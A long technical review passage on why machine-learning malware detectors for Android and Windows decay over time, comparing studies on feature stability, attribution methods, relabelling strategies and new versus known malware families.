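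| Network addresses | developers | 10,113 | 34% |
| Requested permissions | Android and developers | 703 | 33% |
| Restricted API calls | Android | 307 | 0% |
| Used permissions | Android | 59 | 0% |
| Hardware components | Android | 32 | 0% |
| Suspicious API calls | Android | 25 | 0% |

About 14,800 of the 30,816 features were new, and the names of app components (the first four rows) made up 70% of the new ones. The four groups that Android alone defines contain only 423 features. Their Diff of zero is unsurprising, since they come from closed lists and 75,000 apps had three years to use each feature at least once.

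Diff also gives the same weight to a name that appears in one app as to a name that appears in a thousand. A typical app from 2020 could therefore contain mostly familiar strings even though half of all distinct strings were new.

### Deleting the component names

Minnei and colleagues trained a second detector without the most volatile features, which were the activities, services, receivers and providers. Its precision was similar to that of the full detector, but its recall and F1 were lower in all nine quarters, so the removed features had been helping the full detector.

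Only recall suffered, probably because component names typical of a malware family seldom occur in goodware. These names add detections but few false alarms, so removing them makthe detector miss more malware while its precision stays about the same.

The experiment deleted only component names and kept the network addresses, a third of which were also new. It deleted every component name, including any that had kept the same link with malware for years. Minnei and colleagues themselves suggest reducing the influence of volatile features instead of removing them. Nine quarters may also be too short for a benefit to appear, since capping the weights took more than four years to show one in one of the tests described above.

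The choice of malware may also have favoured names as features. ELSA includes a malicious app only if the antivirus engines' labels place it in a single family. This excludes malware whose family is unclear, for which names copied from related apps would help a detector least.

### Why a short-lived name can be useful

Suppose a component name occurs in 30% of malware in one quarter, 15% in the next and 5% in the one after, and never in goodware. The name is disappearing, but every app that contains it is still malware, so its weight causes no wrong verdicts in any quarter and has no effect once the name is gone. In contrast, U, the unstable feature in the two-feature example, stays common and increasingly points to the wrong class.

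A disappearing name can still do indirect harm if it led ERM to give longer-lasting signs too little weight. Deleting the names before training removes this effect, because the detector then has to rely on the remaining signs. If this effect had been the main cause of missed malware, the second detector should have caught more than the first, at least in the later quarters, but it caught less.

Names last for a while because malware authors reuse code. Minnei and colleagues found that malware contained a smaller share of new features than goodware, although the share in malware rose faster over time. They suggest that much malware is simply modified from earlier malware, whereas goodware is more varied.

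Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, give the same explanation for the importance of names. They looked for small sets of features that were enough for an F1 of at least 0.8. Component names and network addresses made up 77% of the set for apps from 2010 to 2012, Drebin's original period, 60% for 2017, 61% for 2018 and only 21% (four of 19 features) for 2019. But these two groups supply at least 89% of all Drebin's features, so an individual name or address was less likely to be in the set than an individual API call or permission.

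Daoudi and colleagues split each year's apps at random, so their results show that names identify related apps from the same year. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) tested names over a longer period. They built a deliberately naive detector that uses only package names, the labels under which developers group their code, such as `App.OrderBuzz`. They trained it on two years of apps and tested it on the next two, in 18 combinations of period and data source. They kept only the latest version of each app, so the detector could not succeed just by recognising updates.

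The detector's F1 was on average about 5% lower than that of Drebin, the best of six published detectors in the same tests. It beat all six when trained on Google Play apps from 2018 and 2019 and tested on those from 2020 and 2021. Part of the average gap is artificial, because in eight of the 18 combinations the malware and goodware came from different collections, and names can reveal which collection an app came from. In the other ten, both classes came from Google Play.

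Tegegn and Rubin regard package names as unreliable evidence because a name has no necessary connection with what the code does. That is a fair objection to using names in a detector meant to recognise malicious behaviour. But when software changes naturally over a year or two, a package name can predict malware about as well as a feature that reflects what the code does.

### Familiar features that change sides

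A feature can also be unstable even if it is as old as Android. Daoudi and colleagues report how many apps call `getSystemService`, a function that apps use to reach the phone's built-in services. This function is one of the suspicious API calls, a group in which Minnei and colleagues found no new features.

| Apps from | Malware with the call | Goodware with the call | Malware in the family jiagu |
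|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–12 | 82% | 72% | under 1% |
| 2017 | 75% | 97% | 28% |
| 2018 | 39% | 98% | 50% |
| 2019 | 17% | 98% | 79% |

In the oldest apps, the call was a weak sign of malware. By 2019 it was such a strong sign of goodware that a detector using only the call reached an F1 of 0.80 in cross-validation. The change closely follows the growth of jiagu, which suggests that most jiagu apps lack the call and that other malware kept using it about as often as before. If a detector were trained on all three recent years together, 44% of the malware in its training data would make the call, compared with 17% of the malware from the latest year.

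Newness and instability are therefore separate properties that cause different problems. A string that first appears after training cannot mislead the detector, but the weight for a familiar string keeps affecting every app that contains it, even if the string no longer means the same thing. Deleting component names would not remove `getSystemService` or most of the features that Angioni and colleagues ranked as unstable, such as the `PACKAGE_ADDED` message and the call to an old encryption method, both of which Android defines.

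### Scoring whether associations last

The stability score of Minnei, Manca and colleagues measures whether a feature's link with the label lasts from the training set to the next batch of apps, which covers a quarter for ELSA and a month for EMBER. A link counts only if it is statistically significant (*p* below 0.05) in a Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which is based on how often a random malicious app has a higher value than a random legitimate one. For Drebin's yes-or-no features, the link's direction depends on whether a larger proportion of malware or of goodware has the feature.

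Here are four invented features, with training and test sets of the same size as ELSA's. The records show a significant link with malware as +1, one with goodware as −1, and no significant link as 0:

| Feature | Training: malware / goodware | Next quarter: malware / goodware | Records | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send texts | 40% / 5% | 30% / 5% | +1, +1 | 1 |
| An API call | 30% / 20% | 20% / 35% | +1, −1 | −1 |
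| A component name | 3% / 0% | 0% / 0% | +1, 0 | −1 |
| Permission to vibrate | 20.1% / 20.0% | 20.5% / 20.0% | 0, 0 | 0 |

The stability score is (1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.25. The API call and the component name each count as −1, although the call would mislead a detector trained on these data, while the name would merely provide no evidence. The score therefore treats these two kinds of change the same way, whereas the deletion experiment helps to separate them.

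The score can also fall below zero without any drift. At the 0.05 threshold, about one in twenty features with no link to the label will appear significant in any one set by chance. Such a feature has a nearly 10% chance of being significant in exactly one of the two sets, in which case it loses a point. If no features were linked to the label, the expected score would be about −0.1.

### The correlation with F1

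The stability score correlates with F1 at 0.58 on ELSA and 0.72 on EMBER. Minnei, Manca and colleagues calculated these correlations by pooling results from four retraining schemes, from no retraining to retraining with every label, over ten quarters of Android apps and 23 months of Windows programs. Each data point is one random forest in one period, which gives 40 points for Android and 92 for Windows.

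Differences between schemes can produce a correlation, and so can the dates, because all four detectors are tested on the same apps in a given quarter. If a new family makes one quarter difficult, all four may lose F1 while the score drops for all four training sets. The points are therefore not independent, and the study's *p*-values (0.0002 for both correlations) overstate the evidence.

On EMBER, the share of malware also varies from month to month. A month with little malware lowers precision, and hence F1, even if the detector works as well as before. It also lowers the stability score, because fewer real associations reach significance. F1 and the stability score could therefore fall together even if no feature's association with the label changed. The break between EMBER's 2017 and 2018 data may have a similar effect.

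Comparing the four schemes within each period, and the periods within one scheme, would separate the effect of the schemes from that of the dates. Minnei, Manca and colleagues pooled the data because ten quarters are too few to test each scheme separately on ELSA.

Even without these problems, the correlation would not measure how much the detector relies on each feature. The score counts every feature equally, including those to which the detector gives almost no weight. A hundred unstable features could ruin a detector while the other 9,900 kept the average high. Minnei, Manca and colleagues note that detectors with similar stability scores can have quite different F1 scores.

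### Retraining with few labels

The same study gives more direct evidence of what an old detector lacks. After each test period, the developer adds some of the new apps to the training data and retrains the detector. In one version, an expert labels a small share of the new apps. In another, the detector labels the apps itself, and the developer keeps only its most confident predictions as pseudo-labels.

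Manca, Minnei and colleagues, in *A Comparative Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Android Malware Detection*, had already tested the first version on ELSA. Labelling 625 of the 6,250 apps in each quarter gave F1 scores comparable to labelling them all, with almost every selection method they tried. The later study added Windows programs and pseudo-labels. These are average F1 scores, with the detector's threshold set so that it wrongly flags 1% of goodware:

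| New labels in each period | Support vector machine, Android | Random forest, Android | Random forest, Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no retraining | 0.800 | 0.781 | 0.663 |
| Pseudo-labels only, best setting | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.609 |
| Pseudo-labels only, worst setting | 0.707 | 0.750 | 0.546 |
| 1% of apps, chosen at random | 0.785 | 0.780 | 0.767 |
| 1% of apps, chosen by BADGE | 0.829 | 0.801 | 0.783 |
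| 10% of apps, chosen at random | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.865 |
| 10% of apps, chosen by BADGE | 0.863 | 0.844 | 0.903 |
| All apps | 0.854 | 0.861 | 0.914 |

BADGE chooses which apps to label by looking for ones that would change the detector a lot, and in different ways from each other. With a tenth of the labels, it recovers most or all of the benefit of full labelling. Pseudo-labels alone never improved the detector, and on Windows they made it much worse.

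The two-feature example shows how this can happen with 100 labelled apps from 2014 and 100 unlabelled ones from 2015. The old detector is confident about the 56 new apps in which U and S agree, so it gives them pseudo-labels, eight of which are wrong. Both features match every pseudo-label, so retraining raises the weight of U from 2.20 to 2.48 and that of S from 1.39 to 1.67. The detector becomes more confident, but it still follows U whenever the two features disagree. Training with true labels for the 100 apps from 2015 would have made it follow S instead, as shown earlier.

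Which apps the developer labels matters for the same reason. If the developer labels apps from 2015 at random, S becomes the dominant feature only after more than 50 labels. If the developer labels only the apps in which the features disagree, which are the ones the detector is least certain about, 23 labels are enough.

Pseudo-labels can help once some true labels have corrected the detector. On ELSA, with true labels for 1% of the apps, the best combination added pseudo-labels for another 20% and outperformed the true labels alone. The advantage shrank as the number of true labels grew. *An Experimental Analysis of Semi-supervised Learning for Malware Detection* (Minnei, Piras and colleagues, 2025) also reports that Android detectors improved with a small pool of true labels and pseudo-labels for about 10% of the apps. The 2026 tests used fixed quotas of pseudo-labels, so they don't show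 whether methods that adapt their confidence thresholds, such as *ADAPT*, can avoid the damage.

The old detector's main problem was a lack of information about which newer apps were malware, rather than a lack of exposure to those apps. True labels for a random 10% of each batch led to a higher F1 on both platforms than pseudo-labels for 80%, even though the pseudo-labels gave the detector far more new apps. Changed associations would cause this problem, as in the two-feature example. So would a new malware family, if the old detector confidently labelled its members as goodware.

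## Which features a neural detector relies on

DeepDrebin has no single weight per feature, so researchers have to estimate how much it relies on each one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Temporal Invariance in Android Malware Detectors*, the preprint of *TIF*, and compared the features DeepDrebin used most with those that best separated malware from goodware. They concluded that ERM had made the network rely on unstable features although the training data contained better ones. Their conclusion is the most direct statement of the ERM explanation, but the experiment only partly supports it.

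### Stable and discriminative features

Zheng and colleagues call the share of apps that contain a feature its active ratio. For a feature *f* and a set of apps *S*,

r(f, S) = (number of apps in *S* that contain *f*) / (number of apps in *S*)

A feature is stable if its active ratio in every sufficiently large subset of the apps is within a small ε of its ratio in the whole set. It is discriminative if its active ratios in malware and in goodware differ by at least δ. Features with both properties represent invariance, which here means malicious behaviour that persists while the code changes.

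Suppose that a tenth of all apps are malware, ε is 5 percentage points and δ is 30. Here are four invented features:

| Feature | Training: malware / goodware | Training: all apps | Later: malware / goodware | Later: all apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permission | 50% / 10% | 14% | 50% / 10% | 14% |
| Internet access | 95% / 95% | 95% | 95% / 95% | 95% |
| An old cipher | 40% / 10% | 13% | 4% / 1% | 1.3% |
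| An API call | 50% / 10% | 14% | 5% / 15% | 14% |

The permission is stable and discriminative, while internet access is stable but doesn't help separate the classes. The cipher counts as unstable because its overall ratio falls by almost 12 points, yet in both periods 31% of the apps that contain it are malware. The API call counts as stable because 14% of apps make it in both periods, but malware makes up 36% of those apps in training and only 4% later.

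Like U in the two-feature example, the call appears stable even though its link with malware changes. Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues call this kind of change "real concept drift" in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (2025).

The overall ratio can also change when nothing about the feature has. If malware rises from 10% to 30% of all apps, the permission's active ratio rises from 14% to 22%. This is realistic because, in the larger collection used for the revised paper's main tests, malware makes up 10% of the apps from 2014 and 30% of those from 2015.

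Read literally, the two definitions conflict. If malware by itself counts as a sufficiently large subset, the permission is not stable, because its ratio there is 50%, 36 points from its overall ratio. Any strongly discriminative feature would fail the same way. The definition of stability works only if every subset has the same mix of malware and goodware.

In the experiment itself, Zheng and colleagues tracked discriminability as an absolute difference, which does not depend on the class mix but ignores which class has the feature more often. By this measure, `getSystemService` became eight times as discriminative. In the data of Daoudi and colleagues, the class that used this call more often changed. Zheng and colleagues also mention the call as an example of behaviour that adware families share.

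### How Integrated Gradients works

To estimate reliance, Zheng and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, which divides a network's output for one app among the app's features. It works like this:

1. Choose a baseline, typically an app with no features at all.
2. Move from the baseline to the real app in small steps, raising all the app's features together from 0 to 1.
3. At each step, calculate how steeply the output would rise if one feature increased slightly.
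4. Average these slopes for each feature, and multiply by how far the feature moved (1 if the app contains it, 0 if not).

The results add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the app and the baseline. For a linear detector, each feature's slope is always its weight, so the method returns the weights of the features present.

In a neural network, an attribution does not show what would happen if the feature were missing. Consider three small networks that each give an output of 4 to an app with a certain permission and a certain call, and 0 to an app with neither:

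| What the network computes | Attribution to each feature | Output without the call |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × permission + 2 × call | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × max(0, permission + call − 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 4 × min(1, permission + call) | 2 | 4 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions in all three cases, but removing the call halves the output of the additive network, reduces the output to zero when the network needs both features, and doesn't change it when either feature is enough. The method also evaluates the network on apps that can't exist, such as one that half requests a permission.

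### The ten features DeepDrebin used most

Zheng and colleagues randomly sampled 110,723 legitimate and 20,790 malicious apps, dated 2014 to 2021, from AndroZoo. They trained DeepDrebin on the 2014 apps and divided the rest, in date order, into 30 test intervals. They selected the ten most discriminative features from the training apps. They also selected the ten most important according to Integrated Gradients, adding random binary noise and averaging five runs to make the ranking more robust. They then tracked the discriminability of both groups over time.

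The ten most discriminative training features continued to separate malware from goodware while the network's macro-F1 kept falling. The ten features the network used most fluctuated in how well they separated the two classes. Zheng and colleagues add that these features failed to distinguish the classes even during training.

Their examples of highly discriminative features are `Runtime.exec`, a call that runs a system command, and `GET_TASKS`, a permission to see which other apps are running. Both often accompany operations that need high privileges, and legitimate apps rarely use them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the training data contain stable, discriminative features and that current detectors "fail to learn these features".

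In the two-feature example, ERM favoured U because U was the more discriminative feature in 2014. DeepDrebin's case differs somewhat. The ten most discriminative features of 2014 were also lasting ones, so simply preferring the strongest past associations would have worked well. If DeepDrebin neglected those features, something else must be the cause, perhaps combinations of weaker features or the training biases that Nagarajan and colleagues describe.

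The comparison between the two groups is also uneven, because Zheng and colleagues chose the discriminative features from the training apps but ranked importance on the test apps. Integrated Gradients assigns zero importance to a feature that an app lacks, so a feature's average importance tends to rise as more apps contain it. Ranking on test apps therefore favours features that became common after 2014, and these are likely to fluctuate.

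The revised paper shows how much a feature ranking can depend on the apps used to compute it. For the adware family Airpush, only five of DeepDrebin's ten most important features in the training apps remain in the top ten in later apps, even though the network is the same. One of the five, `http://schemas.android.com/apk/res-auto`, ranks first in the training apps and second in the later ones. It is a standard identifier in Android layout files and has nothing to do with malicious behaviour. The network therefore seems to use incidental strings, but this one remained important in the later apps.

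### Why a sound detector might not use the most discriminative features

A feature can be much more common in malware than in goodware and still be weak evidence that an app is malware. The permission in the first table is 40 percentage points more common in malware, yet only 36% of the apps that request it are malware. The frequency of a component name found in 3% of malware and 0.01% of goodware differs by only 3 points, but 97% of the apps that contain it are malware. A good detector would give the name much more weight than the permission, provided malware kept using the name.

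Features that are each predictive alone can be redundant together. Android originally required the `GET_TASKS` permission for the call `getRunningTasks`, so an app that made the call usually requested the permission too. The call is among DeepDrebin's ten most important features for later Airpush apps. DeepDrebin may therefore get much of the information in `GET_TASKS` from the call, even if it gives the permission little weight.

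SHAP, another attribution method, measures how much a prediction changes, on average, when a feature joins different groups of other features. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, proved that if *m* features carry exactly the same information and the classifier uses only one of them, the "conditional" form of SHAP, which infers missing features from known ones, gives each of them 1/*m* of the credit. With four such features, the three unused ones get three quarters of the credit. When Mohseni and colleagues added redundant features to Windows detectors, credit moved away from the features in use roughly as predicted, while the detectors' performance stayed the same.

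Integrated Gradients avoids that error, because a feature that never affects the output has a slope of zero. But if a network uses the call and ignores an equally informative permission, the method credits only the call. The permission's low score then looks like a failure to learn, even though using the permission would not change any decision.

A direct test would be to retrain DeepDrebin without the ten features it uses most, or train it only on the ten most discriminative ones, and compare the scores on later apps. Detection scores alone can't replace this test, because Tegegn and Rubin's package-name detector also scored well.

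### Measuring all the features

In the revised paper, Zheng and colleagues look beyond the top ten features. They multiply each feature's discriminability in the current set of apps by its importance for malware, then add up the products. For malware from families in the training set, DeepDrebin's total fell 56%, from 27.22 in training to 11.98 in the last of ten test periods, so the decline affects much more than a handful of features.

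However, the total can fall for two reasons. The features that the network uses may separate the classes less well, as the ERM explanation predicts, or they may occur in fewer of the later apps, which lowers both their importance and the difference in frequency. The old cipher in the first table would lower the total in the second way without becoming misleading.

Zheng and colleagues also report the total for a network trained with their remedy. It was higher in every period. They describe its decline as slower, but over the whole test it fell further, by 61%, from 32.15 to 12.52. The higher total isn't clear evidence of better features, because Integrated Gradients divides up the network's output, so a network with larger outputs gets larger importance scores.

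All these results come from networks trained on apps from 2014. Averaging five runs reduces the effect of the added noise, but it shows whether another network would rely on the same features only if each run used a newly trained network. Decay also affects detectors other than DeepDrebin. Sabbah and colleagues compared nine learning algorithms on two other Android data sets and found that drift was widespread and had no strong link to the type of algorithm, although they used default settings.

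### How explanations change in LAMDA

The LAMDA collection provides independent evidence over a longer period. Haque and colleagues used SHAP to explain a neural detector's outputs for 100 apps from each month between 2013 and 2025. They listed the 100 most important features for each month and compared successive lists by their Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (number of features in both lists) / (number of features in either list)

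The distance was usually close to 0.9, so only about 18 of the 100 features were the same from one month to the next. Two random lists of 100 drawn from LAMDA's 4,561 features would share about two. On API Graph, an older Android collection that covers 2012 to 2018, the lists changed less and became more similar over time.

Haque and colleagues interpret the turnover as a change in what the detector relies on. They do not make clear whether they kept one network throughout or retrained it. If they retrained it, the turnover suggests that networks trained on different periods rely on different features. If they kept it, its weights never changed, and the lists differ only because the apps do.

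SHAP values also depend on which apps are used as the background. Haque and colleagues used a version that fills in missing features from a background sample, with 100 apps for each month. For a linear detector, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value in the app and its average in the background. If an app contains a feature with a weight of 2, the feature's SHAP value is 1.8 when 10% of the background apps have it, but 0.8 when 60% do. The feature could therefore drop off the list even if its weight stayed the same.

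Chance must also account for some of the turnover. A feature that occurs in 2% of apps will be absent from a random sample of 100 apps about 13% of the time. Comparing two samples from the same month would show how much the lists differ without any drift, but the published analysis only compares samples from different months.

The contrast with API Graph is also hard to interpret. When Haque and colleagues extended the lists to 1,000 features, the distance was mostly below 0.3 on API Graph and moderate to high on LAMDA. But lists overlap more by chance when there are fewer features to choose from. Two random lists of 1,000 drawn from 1,200 features would have a distance of about 0.29. The LAMDA analysis therefore shows that explanations vary widely from month to month, but not that the detector relied on features whose link with malware had changed.

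### Changing which features the network can use

Haque and colleagues also trained their detectors on shorter and longer lists of features, which comes closer to an intervention. They kept only features whose variance across apps exceeded a threshold. For yes-or-no features, the three thresholds they tried remove those that occur in fewer than about 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of apps. These are the average F1 scores for 2018 to 2025, with training data from 2013 and 2014:

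| Detector | About 920 features | 4,561 features | 25,460 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| XGBoost, another ensemble of decision trees | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

In the training years, the neural network scored between 0.96 and 0.98 with every list. Rare features therefore made almost no difference at first but were associated with a clearly lower score later. This supports the ERM explanation better than the SHAP lists do, because the experiment changed what the network could rely on and measured the result.

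XGBoost did better with more features, though, so adding features does not harm every learning method. The scores also vary widely between years. Haque and colleagues selected the features using apps from every year of the collection, so the short list is biased towards strings that stayed common, which a developer in 2014 could not have identified in advance.

F1 also understates how well the neural network separated malicious apps from legitimate ones. With the standard list of 4,561 features, a randomly chosen malicious app from 2018 onwards had an 84% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, compared with 99% in the training years and 50% for guessing. Kamol and colleagues, who chose their features using only apps from 2013, measured 81% for a similar network in their latest test years, although its F1 was 0.28. Both networks had learned some associations that lasted,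 but later malware often still scored below the detection threshold.

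## Variants of known families compared with new families

After training, a detector encounters both modified members of families it was trained on and members of families it has never seen. If new families caused nearly all the decay in performance, the ERM explanation would be much weaker, because a detector can't learn from 2014 data to recognise a family that did not yet exist. Decay among known families is better evidence for the explanation, since the training data contained examples of those families.

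### Airpush and Hiddad

The two versions of Airpush described earlier start their notification service differently. Zheng and colleagues found that both still fetch advertisements from a web address without interrupting the user, and keep pushing them through a background service. Hiddad, an adware family missing from the 2014 training data, also downloads advertisements and pushes them from the background, though its download code is simpler.

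The features that DeepDrebin relied on changed more than this behaviour did. These are the ranks of some of its ten most important features for each group of apps:

| Feature | Airpush in training | Later Airpush | Hiddad |
|---|---|---|---|
| `res-auto`, a layout-file identifier | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| `play.google.com/store` | 2 | 1 | – |
| Permission for precise location | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Permission to see the Wi-Fi state | 8 | 9 | 5 |
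| Call that lists the user's accounts | 4 | – | – |
| Permission to read browser history | 7 | – | – |
| Permission to read the phone's state | 10 | – | – |
| Call that requests location updates | – | 3 | 4 |
| `PACKAGE_ADDED` | – | 7 | 3 |
| Call that lists running tasks | – | 8 | 6 |

Hiddad's full list shares three features with the list for the training Airpush apps and seven with the list for the later Airpush apps. The two Airpush lists share only five. In this case the period seems to matter more than the family, perhaps because apps written at the same time use the same parts of Android. Android 6.0, for instance, removed the browser-history permission in 2015.

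Other features, such as those for opening a web connection, remain in the code of all three samples, but many legitimate apps have them too.

### How each kind of change causes errors

Suppose a linear detector adds 0.9 to an app's score for a timer, 0.8 for a certain advertising server and 0.4 for the call that posts a notification, and flags any app that scores above 1. The original adware scores 2.1. A variant without the timer scores 1.2, and the detector still catches it. If the variant also uses a different server, it scores 0.4 and the detector misses it. ERM left the notification call with a small weight because the timer and the server already identified the training samples well.

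A new family that posts notifications but has never used that timer or server also scores 0.4, even though it has not lost any features.

A change in the mix of families, like the decline of Dowgin, can make a feature much less predictive of malware. Suppose a tenth of all apps are malware, and a feature occurs in 80% of family A, 5% of family B and 5% of goodware. If A supplies 60% of the malware and B the rest, 53% of the apps with the feature are malicious. If A's share of the malware falls to 10%, that proportion drops to 22%.

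### Separate tests of known and new families

Zheng and colleagues trained DeepDrebin on apps from 2014 and divided the later malware according to whether its family appeared in the training data. They sorted each group by date and cut it into ten segments of equal size. These are some of the AUT scores for ordinary DeepDrebin:

| Segment | Known families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.911 | 0.903 |
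| 2 | 0.880 | 0.860 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.764 |
| 6 | 0.758 | 0.705 |
| 8 | 0.733 | 0.678 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.658 |

The score fell by 0.197 on known families and by 0.245 on new ones, so new families alone cannot explain the decay. The total that combines each feature's importance with its discriminability also fell by similar amounts, 56% for known families and 61% for new ones. Invariant training raised the scores in both groups, but they still declined.

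New families start at 0.903, almost level with known ones, which is odd. Zheng and colleagues compute the scores "starting from the validation set", which consists of apps from 2014. If each score is a running average from that point, the first is partly a score on familiar apps, and the later ones understate the decline. Undoing such an average would give about 0.59 for known families and 0.54 for new ones at the end of the test, making the two declines even more similar.

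The segments of the two groups also cover different dates. About 40% of the new-family malware comes from 2015, compared with 22% of the malware counted as known, so the rows of the table compare the two groups at different times.

New families make up only about a sixth of the later malware, according to Zheng and colleagues' yearly counts. If the detector misses similar shares of the malware from new and known families, most of the malware it misses belongs to known families.

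### Unreliable family names

That conclusion depends on the family labels, which come from the names that antivirus engines give to malware. Engines often use different names for the same sample, so researchers use programs to reconcile the names. In 2023 Chow and colleagues used one of these, AVClass2, on a collection of Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and found 177 families. *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) lists 492 families for the same collection.

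Some samples have no family name. Zheng and colleagues count these as known, and they make up almost a third of the later malware counted that way. Most of them date from 2017 and 2018, when they outnumber the samples with a family name. If all of them belonged to new families, the share of new families in the later malware would rise from about 16% to 43%.

### The families behind Drebin's drops

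*Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (Chow et al., 2023) looked for the families that caused the drops in performance. The researchers kept the five largest malware families in the collection and trained a linear support vector machine on Drebin features from the first half of 2014. For each later month, they tested this detector on half of the apps. They then added the other half to the training data and trained a second detector, called an oracle because it has seen part of the month it is tested on. If the oracle performs much better, the month contains something the first detector could not learn from the early data.

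The oracle's lead grew most in July 2016, January 2017 and October 2018. The additional malware it caught was almost all Airpush in July 2016, and Airpush and Dnotua in the other two months. Dnotua is a family of unwanted software that may request full control of the phone or install other apps. It was absent from the training months and became common in January 2017. Kan and colleagues had measured drops in Drebin's F1 in early 2017 and late 2018, so these two families probably account for much of those drops.

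To check Dnotua's role, Chow and colleagues added six months of its samples to the original training data. The detector then did much better across the test period, although its F1 still dropped in places. Because the added samples dated from after the original training period, the experiment was useful for diagnosis but was not a realistic test.

The oracle recognised Dnotua mainly by two features. The call `startService`, which starts a background service, occurs in 88% of Dnotua samples and 6% of goodware. The address `googletagmanager.com` occurs in 89% of Dnotua samples but also in 39% of goodware. Both features had very little weight in the original detector.

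The monthly retraining experiments did not show whether old signs of malware had stopped working or detecting new families required signs that had carried little weight. The second was the main problem with Dnotua, so its arrival isn't evidence that ERM chose badly among the signs available in 2014.

Airpush is different because the training data did contain it. The address `market.android.com`, which occurs in 52% of Airpush samples and under 1% of goodware, was far more important to the oracle than to the original detector. It is also among DeepDrebin's ten most important features for later Airpush apps, but not for those in the training data.

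Chow and colleagues also trained a separate detector on each family, using goodware and that family's malware from the first six months of 2014. For Dnotua they used its first months in 2017. These are the shares of later malware that each detector caught:

| Trained on | Dowgin | Kuguo | Airpush | Revmob | Dnotua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowgin | 84% | 94% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Kuguo | 61% | 37% | 19% | 7% | 1% |
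| Airpush | 3% | 3% | 51% | 3% | under 1% |
| Revmob | under 1% | 0% | 11% | 100% | 0% |
| Dnotua | 54% | 41% | 17% | 2% | 99% |

The detector for Revmob did not decay at all. It relied mostly on two web addresses of the RevMob advertising network, which stayed its most important features in all three months that Chow and colleagues examined. An incidental feature can therefore last for years. For Airpush, by contrast, only the layout-file identifier was among the five most important features in all three months.

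The results for Kuguo show that a family name is a poor guide to which samples resemble each other. The detector trained on Kuguo caught 37% of later Kuguo samples, while the one trained on Dowgin, a similar adware family, caught 94% of them. By contrast, detectors trained on other families caught at most about 1% of Dnotua samples.

Dnotua also casts doubt on the known-family scores of Zheng and colleagues, whose data set extends this collection. They count only 941 samples from new families in 2017 and 2018, even though Dnotua is one of the collection's five largest families and became common in those years. They also count as known the 8,903 samples from those years that have no family name, and many of these may be Dnotua. If so, known families could contribute less than the figure of four fifths suggests, though Airpush shows that they contribute something.

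### Three forms of Android drift

At the ASIA CCS security conference in 2026, Han, Wang and colleagues, in *ALPHA*, proposed a way to measure new families, variants and changing family proportions separately. For new families, they estimate how many later apps have combinations of features that hardly occur in the training data. For changing proportions, they compare how densely training apps and later apps fill the regions that both occupy. For variants, they consider many slightly different versions of the classifier. If a share *q* of the versions flags an app, the chance that two random versions disagree about it is

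disagreement = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

This is 0.5 when half of the versions flag the app, and 0.18 when a tenth do.

A change in a single feature can be harmful, as two samples from the lockscreen family show. They differ only in a call that starts playing media, and fewer than 1% of the training apps with this call were malware. The classifier labelled both samples goodware, with a disagreement of 0.48 for the one without the call and 0.31 for the one with it. After Han and colleagues added the true label of the sample without the call and retrained the classifier, it detected both.

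In practice the measures overlap. Apps from new families fell outside the range of the training data more often than apps from known families, by 32 to 48 percentage points depending on the year. But some apps from known families also fell outside it, as did most of the apps selected for high disagreement. Han and colleagues had deliberately thinned this data set to increase the drift, so it does not show how common each form is naturally.

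Their method for updating a detector has one step for each form of drift, and they tested what happens without each step. The apps came from AndroZoo, dated 2019 to 2021, with 50 new labels a month:

| Steps used | F1 with Drebin features | F1 with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Without the step for new families | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Without the step for variants | 0.65 | 0.69 |
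| Without the step for family proportions | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With Drebin features, correcting for family proportions helped most and the step for variants hardly mattered. With features learned by a neural network, the three steps helped about equally. These results measure how well each remedy works, which is only indirect evidence of how much damage each form of drift does, because a weak remedy would produce only a small improvement even if the drift were very damaging.

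### Six Windows families

Decay also varies between families on Windows. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) studied the six largest Windows malware families in EMBER2024. They trained small decision trees to separate each family from legitimate programs, using only ten of the 2,568 features. They retrained the trees every two months and tested them on data from the next two months.

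Accuracy settled at around 98% for four families (xmrig, berbew, expiro and cosmu), but for wacatac it dropped to 60% in the middle of the year, despite regular retraining. The label may partly explain this, because Microsoft's antivirus often uses the name Wacatac for generic detections, so this "family" may mix unrelated programs. The ten features may also suit the other families better.

Each path through a decision tree is a rule, such as "if this value is high and that one is low, the program is malware". Kalný and colleagues measured how much the importance of each feature in these rules changed from one period to the next, and compared this with the change in accuracy in the following period. By one measure, the correlation was 0.8 for the wacatac family and −0.85 for cosmu, so changes in the rules did not predict loss of accuracy in the same way for every family. EMBER2024 covers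 64 weeks, or about seven two-month periods, and correlations based on so few points can easily arise by chance.

The link was more consistent when the trees had to tell two malware families apart, with an average correlation of 0.42 for the best measure. Kalný and colleagues suggest that the stable characteristics of legitimate programs otherwise hide changes within a family. A detector can separate a family from legitimate programs by broad, lasting differences, even as the details that distinguish the family from related ones change.

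### Changes in goodware

Goodware contributed little to the decay in the 2023 study by Chow and colleagues. They trained another oracle that received the new month's malware but none of its goodware, and it did about as well as the oracle that received both. Goodware from early 2014 evidently still represented later goodware well enough for this detector.

This is compatible with the rise in Drebin's false alarms that Kan and colleagues measured on the same collection, because false alarms had little effect on F1 there.

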